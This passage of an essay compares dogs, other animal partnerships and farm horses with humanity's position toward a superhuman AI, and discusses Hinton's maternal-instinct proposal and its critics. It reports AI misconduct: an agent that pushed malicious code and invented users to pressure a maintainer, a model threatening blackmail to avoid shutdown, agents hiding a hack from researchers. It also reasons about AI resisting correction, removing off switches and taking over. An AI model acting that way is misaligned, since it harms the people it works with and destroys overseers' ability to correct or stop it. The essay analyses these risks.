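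The plant is the stronger party because it controls the supply of oxygen and carbon. The bacteria keep their place by providing nitrogen. Sanctions limit cheating but don't eliminate it, perhaps because an unproductive strain can sometimes escape the penalty by sharing a nodule with a productive one. Strains that fix little or no nitrogen are common in some soils, and legumes cannot reliably keep such strains out of their roots.

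Kiers (2006), who led the 2003 study, later allowed bacteria to fix nitrogen at about 1, 17, 33, 50 or 100 percent of their potential. Bacteria that fixed more nitrogen tended to leave more descendants. The plants also imposed more severe sanctions when they received nitrate, another source of nitrogen. This fits the idea of an outside option, the best a party could do without its current partner. Nitrate gave the plants a better outside option, so they needed their bacteria less and gave the poor performers less.

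A soybean in poor soil may depend on rhizobia, but not on any one strain. Similarly, a shepherd may need a dog to manage a flock but still find a particular dog easy to replace.

### Cleaner fish and clients that can leave

Cleaner wrasse are small reef fish that eat parasites off the skin of other fish, which biologists call their clients. They would rather eat the client's mucus, which protects its skin. A client usually jolts when a cleaner bites it, so observers can count how often cleaners cheat.

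The client cannot cheat in return, but it can end the visit. Clients that can reach several cleaners typically swim off, while those with access to only one tend to chase the cleaner. Bshary and Grutter concluded in *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism* that both responses make cleaners more cooperative.

Neither species decides whether the other survives, so neither is the stronger party in the full sense. Within a single visit, though, the client has more power than the other if it can easily go elsewhere. It has less power if covered in parasites, because it then has more to lose by leaving.

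Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, modelled how this changes during a visit. In their model, the client's gain from staying a moment longer is

gain = need − time elapsed − exploitation

The client's need depends on how many parasites it had at the start. Staying becomes less worthwhile over time because fewer parasites are left to remove. If exploitation is 0.3, a client with a need of 0.6 gains 0.1 from staying at time 0.2. At time 0.4, with the same exploitation, staying would make it 0.1 worse off, so it would leave.

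The cleaner does not know how much the client needs it. It does best by cheating more at the start of a visit, when most clients will tolerate cheating, and less as the visit goes on. This holds even if the two fish never meet again.

Pessina and colleagues tested the prediction on two species of cleaner wrasse at Moorea in French Polynesia. They analysed 84 filmed visits in which the client jolted at least twice. The gap between the first and second jolts was longer than the wait for the first, by about 38 percent for the bluestreak and 89 percent for the bicolour.

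They also fed captive cleaners from plates that stood in for clients. Each plate had 15 bits of a flake mixture and three of prawn, which the fish preferred. When a fish ate prawn, the experimenter took the plate away half the time, as a client might leave after a bite. Both species ate more flakes before their second piece of prawn than before their first, so these fish also became more cooperative as the "visit" went on.

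Bicolour cleaners also cheat more often overall than bluestreak cleaners. Bluestreak cleaners stay at fixed stations, which a dissatisfied client can avoid next time. Bicolour cleaners roam, so clients find it harder to choose between them. A client's power to leave therefore protects it better when it can choose whom to visit next, and few pet dogs have a comparable choice of owner.

### Honeyguides and the people who follow them

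The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax and knows where wild bees nest, but it can rarely get at the wax by itself. People can drive off the bees with smoke and open the nest with an axe. The bird attracts a person with a chattering call and flies from tree to tree towards the nest. The person takes the honey and the bird eats leftover wax.

Yao honey-hunters in northern Mozambique call the birds too, with a loud trill followed by a grunt. Spottiswoode, Begg and Begg tested whether this call does more than reveal that a person is nearby in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016). They played recordings on 72 walks, according to Why Evolution Is True's *Honeyguides and humans* (2016). The chance of being guided was about 33 percent with other human or animal sounds, and the Yao call raised it to 66 percent. The overall chance of finding a bees' nest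 this way rose from 17 to 54 percent.

People's calls to honeyguides differ from place to place, and the birds seem to learn the local one. The Hadza of northern Tanzania whistle to them. In *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides*, Spottiswoode and Wood (2023) played the Hadza whistle and the Yao call in Tanzania and Mozambique. In Tanzania, honeyguides began to guide on 82 percent of walks with the Hadza whistle and 24 percent with the Yao call. In Mozambique, the figures were 73 percent with the Yao call and 26 percent with the whistle. Each sound faded at much the same rate in both places, so the birds were not just responding to whichever call carried further.

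Honeyguides and people have therefore changed each other's behavior without either having to breed the other. People control the wax once the nest is open, and the bird cannot make them share it. But the bird is protected because it can live without them. It eats mostly insects and is free to fly away, so people are not the stronger party in the way they are with dogs.

#### Why people share the wax

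People do not always reward honeyguides, even when the birds help them. In *Mutualism and manipulation in Hadza-honeyguide interactions* (2014), Wood, Pontzer and colleagues found that honeyguides increased Hadza men's rate of finding bee nests by 560 percent. These hunts supplied about 8 to 10 percent of the Hadza's diet. Yet the men hid, buried and burned honeycomb to keep the bird hungry so that it would guide them again. The Warao treated their hunting dogs much the same way, for a similar reason.

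Yao hunters, by contrast, consistently leave wax for honeyguides. They believe that if they don't, the birds will show them fewer nests and may lead them to dangerous animals. In *To Bees or Not to Bees*, Lloyd‐Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025) looked for evidence of this punishment. In 2018, three of 108 hunts ended at snakes and one at a dead mammal instead of bees. Such mistakes were no more common after people had not provided wax.

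The test was weak because it included only four such hunts and the team could not tell whether the same birds had taken part in earlier ones. Lloyd-Jones and colleagues think the birds probably misremembered where a nest was. They add that the belief in punishment may still benefit honeyguides by encouraging people to keep rewarding them. If so, a human tradition protects the birds' share even though the birds do nothing to enforce it.

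#### When people stop following

van der Wal, Spottiswoode and colleagues (2022), in *Safeguarding human–wildlife cooperation*, reviewed what has become of partnerships like this one. Where people can buy sugar or keep bees, they may no longer need a honeyguide. Honeyguides in some places no longer guide regularly, generations after people stopped following them, although the evidence for this is anecdotal.

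Such partnerships can also end because of harm by outsiders. At Twofold Bay in Australia, people and orcas hunted whales together for nearly a century. European settlers then killed two of the cooperating orcas, and many of the others left. According to van der Wal and colleagues, harm by outsiders was the main reason these partnerships have ended, although rifles, motorboats and larger fishing gear had also reduced people's need for animal partners.

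People can also keep a partnership going out of enjoyment and custom after they have stopped needing it. In *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini*, Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues (2025) interviewed 80 honey-hunters, 77 of whom had followed honeyguides. The hunters could easily buy sugar, and only 12 of the 79 who answered a question about income relied much on selling honey. Most had learned as boys, often while herding cattle, and many still hunted in their spare time. The team recruited them through a radio advert for honey-hunters, so the interviews cannot show how common the practice is.

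### A parasite that makes its host bolder

A weaker party can also change a stronger one's behavior without giving it anything. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled parasite, can infect almost any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. In other hosts, it forms cysts in muscle and brain. It completes its life cycle if a cat eats the host, so a parasite that made its host less careful around cats might leave more descendants. In laboratory studies, some infected rodents were drawn to the smell of cat urine, which healthy ones avoid.

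*Toxoplasma gondii infections are associated with costly boldness toward felids* (2021) used three decades of observations to look for this effect in wild hyenas. Infected cubs went closer to lions than uninfected cubs did, and lions killed the infected cubs at a higher rate. These results are consistent with the parasite having evolved to manipulate its hosts, but the paper notes that the boldness could also be a side effect.

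Wolves catch the parasite too. In *Parasitic infection increases risk-taking in a social, intermediate host carnivore*, Meyer, Cassidy and colleagues (2022) used blood tests from 229 wolves in Yellowstone National Park to estimate that infected wolves had about 11 times the odds of leaving their pack and 46 times the odds of becoming a pack leader. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the range for leadership runs from no effect to a roughly 2,000-fold increase in the odds.

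Bolder wolves may also be more likely to pick up the parasite, for instance because they spend more time where cougars live. Leading a pack doesn't obviously make a wolf more likely to be eaten by a cougar, so any effect the parasite has on wolves may be accidental. Meyer and colleagues found no link between infection and wolves' willingness to approach people, but only 27 wolves in the study were used to people.

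It is hard to say which party is stronger in this case. The parasite depends on a host that does not need it but cannot get rid of it. The host's immune system drives the parasite into cysts, and the infection then usually lasts for life. Apart from this immune response, little stops the parasite from exploiting its host except its need for the host to live until a cat eats it.

If *Toxoplasma* really does attract rodents to the smell of cats, it changes what they seek out in a way that benefits the parasite and harms the rodents. But it doesn't make them care about the parasite. Dogs could likewise have changed what people want without making them want what is good for dogs.

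### A simple model of when a partner stays

Soybeans, client fish and honey-hunters can all give up on a partner, and all have less reason to keep it when they can do well without it. A simple rule describes the stronger party's choice. It keeps the relationship as long as

*b* + *a* − *c* ≥ *v*

Here *b* is the benefit the stronger partner gets from the weaker one, *a* is the value it puts on the weaker partner's welfare, *c* is the cost of keeping the weaker partner, and *v* is what it could get otherwise. All four must be in the same units, such as dollars a week. The stronger partner will accept a cost of at most *b* + *a* − *v*.

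| *b* | *a* | *v* | Highest cost the stronger party will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 11 | It leaves even if the partner costs nothing |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 11 | 4 |

In the first three rows, the partner is equally useful and the stronger party does not care about it. The rows differ only in how well the stronger party could do without the partner. A partner that costs 5 is safe when *v* is 4 but not when *v* is 9.

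Dependence works through *b* and *v*, and alignment works through *a*. The stronger party depends on its partner if the partner provides a lot and nothing else would do nearly as well. Alignment matters most when that dependence has gone. In the last row, the stronger party would be better off alone by any selfish measure, but it still keeps its partner if the cost is no more than 4.

An owner who wants a dog to be well for its own sake has a positive *a*. Enjoying the dog's company is a benefit to the owner and belongs in *b*, though people often confuse it with *a*. Most owners probably have both motives, and usually both lead them to keep the dog. But if the dog would be happier with somebody else, an owner who cares enough about it may let it go, while one who cares only about its company will keep it. So a positive *a* is a reason to keep a partner only if the partner is better off staying.

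The model also doesn't cover how well the stronger party treats a partner it keeps. A Hadza hunter, for example, benefits greatly from a honeyguide but tries to keep it hungry.

### What happened to working horses

The working horses that Deng compared with dogs fit this model. The number of tractors on American farms rose from about 246,000 in 1920 to nearly 4.7 million in 1954, while most of the country's roughly 26 million horses and mules disappeared (Southeast AgNet 2026, from census figures).

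Horses could still pull a plough as well as before, so in the model *b* stayed about the same, but *v* rose. Csorba's *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (1959), a report for the US Department of Agriculture, cites a 1943 study from the American South which found that using a tractor instead of mules cut the per-acre cost of some operations by up to half. A tractor also worked faster and burned no fuel on days it wasn't used, whereas a horse had to eat every day.

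The decline sped up. The number of horses and mules fell by 44 percent from 1920 to 1940, by another 46 percent in the next ten years, and by another 57 percent in the eight years after that. Early tractors were poor substitutes for horses and mules in many jobs, and *v* rose as manufacturers improved tractors and made equipment that farmers could switch from one task to another.

Draft animals lasted longest where farmers had the worst alternatives. Someone growing a few acres of cotton or tobacco usually could not afford a tractor and its implements. The two south-eastern regions where such farms were common had 17 percent of the country's horses and mules in 1920 and more than 38 percent in 1958. As far as anyone knows, farmers there were no fonder of their mules than farmers elsewhere, but they had fewer options.

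Some farmers kept animals they hardly used. About 15 percent of the horses and mules on farms in 1956 did no farm work or were used only for riding. The survey did not record why farmers kept them. Affection may be part of the reason, but so may the pleasure of riding or the trouble of selling an old animal.

Many other working horses became food for pets, most of which did no work. In 1956, slaughterhouses turned 185,000 horses and mules into animal food, mostly for dogs and cats. Csorba gives this as 49 percent of those "disappearing" from farms, but he counts only the net fall in the population. Mares were still having foals, so more animals than that must have died or left, and the true share was lower.

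### Dogs that lost their jobs

When cars replaced horses, some dogs lost their work too. Dalmatians used to run beside carriages and guard them when they stopped, and many people still keep Dalmatians as pets. Yorkshire terriers, which once killed rats in mills and mines, have also become pets.

The model suggests that these dogs did better than horses partly because their company alone was worth the cost of keeping them. Suppose a carriage dog was worth 6 to its owner as a guard and 4 as company, and cost 3 to keep. When the carriage went, *b* fell from 10 to 4. If the owner had no other source of such company, so that *v* was 0, the dog was still worth keeping even with *a* at 0. A carriage horse might have been worth 12 for its work and 2 for pleasure, but cost 8 to keep. Once a car took over the work, only an owner with an *a* of at least 6 would have kept the horse. These numbers are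 invented, but a horse does need far more food and space than a dog, and a car does not replace an animal's company.

Not every kind of dog managed the change. From the sixteenth century onwards, cooks in large British kitchens used turnspit dogs, which ran inside a wheel to turn meat over the fire. Cheap mechanical spits replaced the dogs, which had disappeared by about 1900. People who described turnspits found them ugly, with long bodies and crooked legs, so few may have wanted one as a pet. Otterhounds lost their work when England and Wales protected otters in 1978, and they have barely survived. Breeders in Britain now usually register at most a few dozen puppies a year. Otterhounds are large, loud and shaggy, which makes them harder to keep at home.

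The survival of Dalmatians is therefore weak evidence of alignment, since the company they provide could be enough to explain it, much as enjoyment seems to sustain honey-hunting in Eswatini. Owners who keep paying for a dog that is too old or sick to be much company are better evidence, because for them *b* is low and *c* is high.

Even a high *a* protects mainly the dog the owner already has. A farmer who was fond of an old mare could feed her until she died and then buy a tractor instead of another horse. If every farmer had done this, each of those horses would have had a comfortable old age, but the number of working horses would still have collapsed. The number of dogs could fall in the same way if people found company that suited them better, even if every owner kept loving the dog they had.

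## Whether people could do to AI what dogs did to humans

If AI becomes superhuman, people will be the weaker party, as dogs are to people now. The fourth premise of the canine argument is that whatever led people to look after dogs would also lead such an AI to look after people. But dogs had several advantages that people might lack.

| What helped dogs | Whether people would have it with a superhuman AI |
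|---|---|
| People already had parental feelings | Only if training produces something similar |
| Dogs did useful work for thousands of years | People are useful now, but perhaps not for long |
| Many owners made separate decisions | A few companies build the leading systems, and copies of one model tend to act alike |
| Both sides changed slowly | AI can change a great deal in a few years |
| Nothing cheaper provided the same company | An AI might be able to make a substitute |

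### How well the advantages carry over

People cared for babies long before they met dogs, so a puppy only had to trigger a feeling people already had. AI systems have no such history. They may pick up some affection for people from human writing, but a system can write tenderly without being disposed to act tenderly. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, doubts that today's systems put people's welfare first. He is quoted as saying that their main concern is to achieve whatever goal people give them (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

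Hunters and herders had reason to keep dogs because dogs were useful, and over thousands of years of working together, people also developed affection for dogs and customs around keeping them. People are useful to AI systems too, since they build the chips, run the power stations and decide what the systems work on. But a long history of working with people did not protect horses, so such a history cannot be enough by itself.

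Having many owners protected dogs as a species from any one owner's change of heart. London lost 26 percent of its cats and dogs in September 1939. Suppose each of ten owners has that same chance of giving up their dog. The chance that all ten dogs lose their homes is 0.26¹⁰, or about one in 700,000, if the owners decide independently, but 26 percent if they all follow a single decision.

The single decision is the more realistic case for AI. Copies of one model had the same training, so a reason that leads one copy to stop caring about people would probably lead the others to stop too. Separate AI agents can also work together. Ma describes how hundreds of them hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Hinton, they worked out how to collaborate and hid what they had done from the researchers.

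The two cases also differ in the time available. People have lived with dogs for at least 15,800 years. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton thinks people have only "a couple of years to adapt" to the "alien beings" they are creating. *‘Sock puppets’* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, sees a high risk that AI will take over within three years. These are forecasts, and Hinton admits that nobody knows what AI will be like in ten years.

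Slow change helped because mistakes stayed small. A family that took in a bad dog might lose a sheep, and its neighbours could learn from that. Hinton told the Guardian that people would get no second chance after an AI takeover. But fast change also helps people while they can still correct what they have made, because developers can retrain a model in weeks, whereas breeders need many generations to change a dog.

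The last advantage, the lack of a substitute, may be the hardest for people to keep. Robot pets have not replaced dogs, partly because people are not yet very good at making something like a dog. A superhuman AI would be much better at making things. If it enjoyed conversation or wanted somebody to look after, it might be able to design companions that suited it better than people do and took fewer resources to keep.

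### Building the stronger party

People have one great advantage that dogs lacked, because they are building the stronger party. AI developers choose the data a system learns from and the behaviour they reward, and they can test the system before they release it. If they could give it a lasting concern for people, it wouldn't matter much that evolution had not done so. At a conference in August 2026, Hinton said people might manage this "because we're still in control" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

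In an interview in Zhao (2025), *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, Hinton argues that developers should use that control to choose training data more carefully. He would not teach a child to read from the diaries of serial killers, but developers train models on almost any text they can get. He expects better data to make AI less dangerous but not to solve the whole problem. According to Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* ("Hinton's Latest Interview", 2026), he also wants companies to prove to independent evaluators that a system is safe before they release it, as drug companies must.

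Choosing which values to train into an AI is itself difficult. Hinton points out that people disagree about what is right, for example about whether an army may bomb a city to kill one terrorist. He says that asking an AI to align with human values in general is like asking for a line parallel to two lines that meet at right angles. An AI that cared about everyone's well-being would avoid some of these disputes, but it would still have to decide what to do when helping one person harms another.

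Training also produces only a rough match to what developers intend. In the lecture Field reports, Hinton distinguished between a system that gives answers people like and one that pursues the goals they meant it to have. Christiano gave an example involving Claude, a model that Anthropic had been trying to make honest. In a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to a real software project. When the project's maintainer stood in its way, the agent invented other users to pressure them.

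An online commenter who writes as random developer argues that this sort of failure is normal. Parents raising children, owners training dogs and companies training language models all succeed only approximately, and even a very well-trained dog sometimes steals food.

One reply is that approximate care may be good enough, since hundreds of millions of dogs are alive even though people's concern for them is patchy and often misguided. But an owner whose dog steals food can move the food to a higher shelf, while the weaker party has no such remedy when the flaw is in the stronger one. People can manage an AI's flaws in this way only while they are still the stronger party.

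This also limits how much dog breeding can reassure people about AI. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* argues that dogs became meek because breeders "called the shots" and ruthlessly selected against aggression. Developers currently have that control over AI. But dog breeders never had to finish breeding out aggression before dogs became more powerful than they were.

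### Hinton's mother and baby

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton said that a mother and her baby are "the only model we have" of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he expects any smart AI agent to adopt two subgoals, staying in existence and getting more control, because both help it finish whatever task it has. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. He wants developers to build such a system with something like maternal instincts because he thinks people will not be able to dominate it.

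In the interview with Zhao, he said he thinks evolution did a great deal to make human mothers keep their babies alive. In his account, a mother cannot bear the sound of her baby crying, hormones reward her for being kind to it, and she really does care about it.

These mechanisms can lead to different behavior. A mother who was bothered only by the noise could put in earplugs, while one who cared about the baby would find out what was wrong. An AI trained to reduce human complaints might similarly learn to prevent people from complaining. Developers would therefore need to reproduce the concern itself, but a system that had only learned to dislike signs of distress could look much the same in tests.

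Hinton also thinks an AI could rewrite its own code to delete its concern for people but wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instinct switched off because their babies would suffer.

This is a good argument about stability, because an agent that judges a change by its present aims will tend to reject changes that would defeat them. But the same reasoning applies to mistaken aims. An AI that cared about keeping people calm, but not about whether they flourished, would have just as much reason to resist correction. The argument therefore makes it more important for developers to get the aim right the first time. ABC 17 News reports that Hinton said at Ai4 that he does not know how they could do this, and that he urged researchers to work on the problem.

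He has nevertheless repeated the idea on Canadian radio in February 2026 and at Ai4 in August, where he argued again that AI must care about people more than it cares about itself. He doesn't expect every system to turn out well, and told Zhao that it would take other AI mothers to control a rogue one. This would restore something like the protection that dogs get from having many owners, provided the other AIs did not share the rogue's fault.

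#### Whether dogs are a second example

Dogs look like a counterexample to Hinton's claim that a baby controlling its mother is the only case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A dog is less intelligent than its owner, but its whining gets the owner out of bed at six. If a baby controls its mother by crying, a dog controls its owner in the same sense. Hinton has since put the point more cautiously, saying in Field's report from November 2026 that nature has few examples of less intelligent systems controlling more intelligent ones.

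But dogs may not offer developers a different method to copy, since much of their appeal seems to rely on the same parental feelings, though they do show that those feelings can extend to another species. A mother shares half her genes with her baby, so evolution favoured mothers who cared. Owners do not pass on their genes through their dogs, and an AI would not pass on anything through people unless someone designed it that way. In this respect dogs are the closer comparison, but they are less encouraging, because people abandon dogs far more readily than children.

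Neither relationship is control in the sense used here. The baby's crying works because the mother wants to respond, and if she does not, the baby has no other way to make her. Even maternal care can depend on circumstances, and mothers in many societies have abandoned newborns they could not support. A devoted mother also constantly overrules her baby, for instance by taking away the scissors. The baby has influence and the mother is aligned with its good, but she is in control.

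Hinton seems to accept this for AI, whatever word he uses for the baby. According to Ma, he expects that even a very benevolent superhuman AI would often take control away from people to get things done. His proposal therefore amounts to giving up control and relying on alignment. He told Zhao that technology companies would dislike this because their leaders imagine AI as a brilliant assistant who does the work while they take the credit.

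#### What his critics reply

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who pioneered research on machine vision, rejects the goal itself. zhangxinyue (2025) reports that she called Hinton's approach the wrong way to frame the problem and argued for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and agency". She said nobody should have to give up their dignity because a tool is powerful. This is a serious objection to choosing the baby's position, but it does not explain how people would keep their agency alongside a system far more capable than they are. Hinton starts from the belief that they could not keep it by force.

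Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, considers the metaphor sexist because it treats care and self-sacrifice as naturally female. She also quotes Hinton's remark, made in favour of AI mothers, that you can fire an assistant but "can't fire your mother". Boran wants governance and accountability, and does not consider handing moral responsibility to an imagined caregiver a safety plan. The charge of sexism applies to the wording more than the mechanism, since fathers and adoptive parents also care for children who cannot force them to. Her point about accountability applies whatever people call the AI.

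She also cites the philosopher Paul Thagard, who argues that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. In his view, a machine could at best simulate caring, which wouldn't guarantee how it would behave once its incentives changed. This shows that developers can't simply copy the human mechanism, though something other than hormones might still produce a stable concern for others. People would need an AI to keep protecting them even when it loses something by doing so and nobody is checking. Biology helps to keep mothers protective in those conditions, and no one has yet found an equally well-tested mechanism for machines.

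### Why people don't trade with ants

People might not need an AI to care about them if they had something to sell it. Sceptics often answer that humans don't trade with ants, implying that ants are too weak to have anything people want, and that people could take it if they did. In *We Don't Trade with Ants*, Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that this isn't why humans don't trade with ants.

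Grace writes that ants could do a lot of valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or carrying glue into cracks too small for a human hand. People cannot get these services by robbing ants, because killing a colony yields only some dirt and a few crumbs. Unlike theft, trade can create something new by matching what one party needs with what the other can do.

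She roughly estimates the price of hiring ants to clean a floor. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms, which would cost around $3 in sugar. She allows $5 to make the job attractive. A colony of meat ants takes about three weeks to strip a 1.5-kilogram carcass, or roughly 70 grams a day, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs on its floor. The ants could therefore keep the floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States charges about $35 an hour.

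Grace argues that people don't hire ants because people can't tell ants what to do or that they will be paid for it. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement they made five minutes earlier. But people and AI can talk to each other, so they would not have this communication problem. An AI might have many concepts that people could not grasp, but a useful deal needs only a few shared ones. For example, if people could get ants to understand that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would be better off.

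#### What dogs suggest about trade

Dogs are a useful test of this argument because people can communicate with them, at least a little. A shepherd whistles, the dog turns the flock, and the shepherd later feeds it. Some readers of Grace's essay offered dogs as an example of trade with animals. Others replied that people own dogs, and often shoot or poison those that have no owner or that harm someone.

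A trader can turn down an offer and look for a better one. A honeyguide, for example, can fly away from a hunter who leaves no wax. Defenders of the trade view correctly pointed out that no owner directs everything a dog does, and a sheepdog may refuse to work. But it can't leave to work on another farm, and the shepherd decides how much it eats.

Communication can also make it easier to use force. In one version of Grace's simplest deal with the ants, people spare the ants from slaughter if they leave, which is closer to a threat than a sale. Slaveholders used language to give orders to the people they enslaved. Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger party has a reason to prefer trade only if it can't get the same thing more easily by coercion.

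Grace does not claim that trade would protect people indefinitely. Ants can do many things that humans cannot, but AI may eventually be able to do everything that humans do. She concedes that people would then be less useful to AI than ants could be to people if ants and people could talk to each other. She expects people to keep a range of niche uses for some time, and thinks they might not become useless as easily as the comparison with ants suggests, even if AI takes all power from them.

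Two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, because each can specialise in what it does relatively well. But this does not guarantee the weaker party a living. Suppose a machine could do a person's daily work for $4, and the person needs $10 a day for food and shelter. An AI with no concern for people would pay at most $4. Both sides might gain from a deal at $3, but the person could not live on it. Many working horses were in this position once a tractor could do their work for less than it cost to feed them.

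### What AI needs people for

With *b* for the benefit a partner provides, *c* for its cost and *v* for the outside option, the model from the previous section gives the least concern, *a*, that would keep the weaker party safe:

*a* ≥ *v* + *c* − *b*

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI gains 50 units of benefit from people and loses 10 by keeping them. If its outside option is worth 30, it will keep them even if it doesn't care about them at all. If the outside option rises to 45, it will keep them only if it values their welfare at 5 or more, and if the option rises to 60, that minimum rises to 20. An AI that treats people well while it needs them may therefore stop doing so later, even if they are still doing the same work.

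In late 2026, people are still the stronger party, because they can shut AI systems down and the systems cannot yet run the world's mines, factories and power grids without human help. People therefore provide a very large benefit to AI systems. But AI systems do a growing share of AI research, the work most likely to help later systems do better without people.

Hinton discussed a 30-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT, OpenAI's language model. According to Huxiu, GPT designed an experiment, ran the code and reported back within minutes, where he would have needed about a week. He still had to choose the question, judge the direction of the work and interpret the result, drawing on decades of research. If people and AI kept dividing the work this way, AI would have a reason to keep people who are good at choosing questions.

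Hinton does not expect it to last. *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton thinks AI is close to being able to develop its own successors without human help. In the model, that would raise *v* for research much as better tractors raised it for ploughing. People could stay useful for physical work years longer than for research, because building factories and robots is slower than writing code.

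People also impose an unusual cost on AI because they can switch it off or retrain it. A dog eats and scratches the sofa, but it has no such power over its owner. Hinton described to Zhao a test in which an AI learned that an engineer might turn it off and saw emails suggesting that the engineer was having an affair. The AI threatened to reveal the affair. For a system that wants to keep operating and doesn't care about people, the off switch is part of *c*, which gives it a reason to remove the switch or the people who can use it. Giving up the switch would lower *c*, but people would then rely entirely on *a* and whatever usefulness they had left.

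Even a high value of *b* might protect only a few people. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence: Reasons Not to Preserve* accepts that an AI might have good reasons to keep some humans, but argues that those reasons don't require anything like the present number. An AI that wanted human judgement on research questions might keep a few thousand scientists, but that wouldn't give it a reason to keep eight billion people. Concern for each person's welfare would protect all of them, so much depends on whether developers can create that concern in an AI.

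### Keeping people as pets

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought it would be a good result if a superhuman AI cared for people much as people care for well-loved dogs. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he said, as quoted in *Friendly AI will still be our master*.

Some opponents of superhuman AI agree that this is the best available outcome, and see it as a reason not to build such a system. People in that position would make none of the important decisions about their future and might not understand the decisions made for them. Their keeper could sterilise or kill them. In this view, alignment research is an attempt to produce kinder owners and gives people no lasting control over the owner they get.

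The Mercatus Center expects dependency and domestication to be a more likely danger than extinction. It argues that large differences in intelligence elsewhere have led to submission and parasitism, not annihilation. The history of wolves only partly supports this. People turned some wolves into dogs but exterminated many others, and many other animals have gone extinct because people hunted them or took over their land. Domestication is one possible outcome when a species meets a much more intelligent one, but very few species have been domesticated.

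#### Those who reject it

Sparrow objects to the keeper's power itself. He finds it odd that most people who claim to worry about AI enslaving or destroying humanity try to make it friendly, when one might expect them to call for an end to the research.

In *Will You Be AI's Pet?*, the computer scientist Jones (2026) is more concerned with what comfort does to people. His two dogs eat well, see a vet and do no work. He imagines a "Dog AI Life" in which a system orders groceries, spots illness before symptoms appear and arranges a person's social life. Everything runs smoothly, but people gradually lose the ability to provide for themselves. He compares this with the lives of other pets. A fish lives in a completely artificial world and stays healthy only while whoever runs it is kind and competent. A cat, by contrast, can go out through the flap at night and hunt.

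The cat's life sounds much the best, and it depends on having somewhere else to go, which also protects client fish and honeyguides. To live like this alongside AI, people would have to keep some means of growing food, making decisions and defending themselves without it. That is possible with present systems, which are the subject of most of Jones's practical advice. He describes home sensors that let older people see and interpret their own data instead of reporting on them to somebody else. With a superhuman AI, people could leave only if it allowed them to.

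Defenders of the pet outcome can reply that few people would choose extinction over a comfortable life without power. Children, and adults who need constant care, can have good lives while others make most of their decisions. But children usually grow up, and adults in care have laws and relatives to protect them. People kept by a superhuman AI might have no one else to appeal to.

#### How a keeper might reshape people

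People kept as pets might not stay the same for long. Humans bred wolves into dogs that suited them better, including some that can hardly breathe. *Are we the Wolves now?* describes how an AI might do the same to people. The AI could begin by encouraging people with the traits it preferred to have children together. Later it could introduce genetic changes, perhaps presenting them as a way to prevent disease, until it controlled all human reproduction.

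The essay asks whether this would be bad, since people bred in this way might be healthier and suffer much less. People might choose some of the changes for themselves, such as removing the gene for a fatal illness. But a keeper could also make people content by removing their desire for anything it did not want to provide. They would score well on any measure of happiness and might sincerely approve of the change, but their approval would be weak evidence that the change was good, because the keeper would have produced it.

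Such reshaping is not inevitable. An AI that gave weight to what people want, as well as how pleasant or healthy they are, would have a reason not to change them unless they asked. But owners rarely give that much weight to what their dogs want, so the example of dogs offers little reason to expect that an AI would do so for people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that an AI would keep people even in altered form. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, they argue that most possible minds would not value variety or the welfare of others, and that a superhuman AI built in haste would probably use up the resources that everyone else needs. Soares tells a parable in which an AI kills humanity and then fills galaxies with shows of vaguely human-shaped puppets, which satisfy drives it picked up in training.

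The parable, which does not mention pets, suggests a problem with the hope that AI will keep people because it has learned to like them. The AI might have learned to like something people provide, such as a friendly voice or an interesting reply. Living people would then be only one way to satisfy that liking, and other ways might take fewer resources.

People often start out liking a few features of a dog and come to care about that particular animal. An AI might come to care about particular people in a similar way, and no one can check this yet. But people could already form such attachments when they met dogs, and developers would have to make sure that an AI could too.

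## Whether AI can be domesticated as dogs were

The comparison also works with AI as the dog and people as the breeders. People would keep the friendly systems and get rid of the others, as they did with wolves, rather than have to win the affection of a superhuman AI. They would hope that the friendliness lasted once AI became the stronger party.

### Chatbots that please people

Cowen predicts a version of this for chatbots in his Marginal Revolution post. He says the chatbots that please people most "will be allowed to reproduce" through recommendations and marketing. He expects people to grow fond of their chatbots in return and spend too much on them, and he imagines suppliers selling things meant to please the chatbot.

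He also suggests that very smart chatbots might learn from dogs how to make people love them. This is less comforting than selection. If people keep only friendly chatbots, friendliness may become part of the chatbots' character, but a chatbot that has learned what people find lovable can use that knowledge whatever its aims are.

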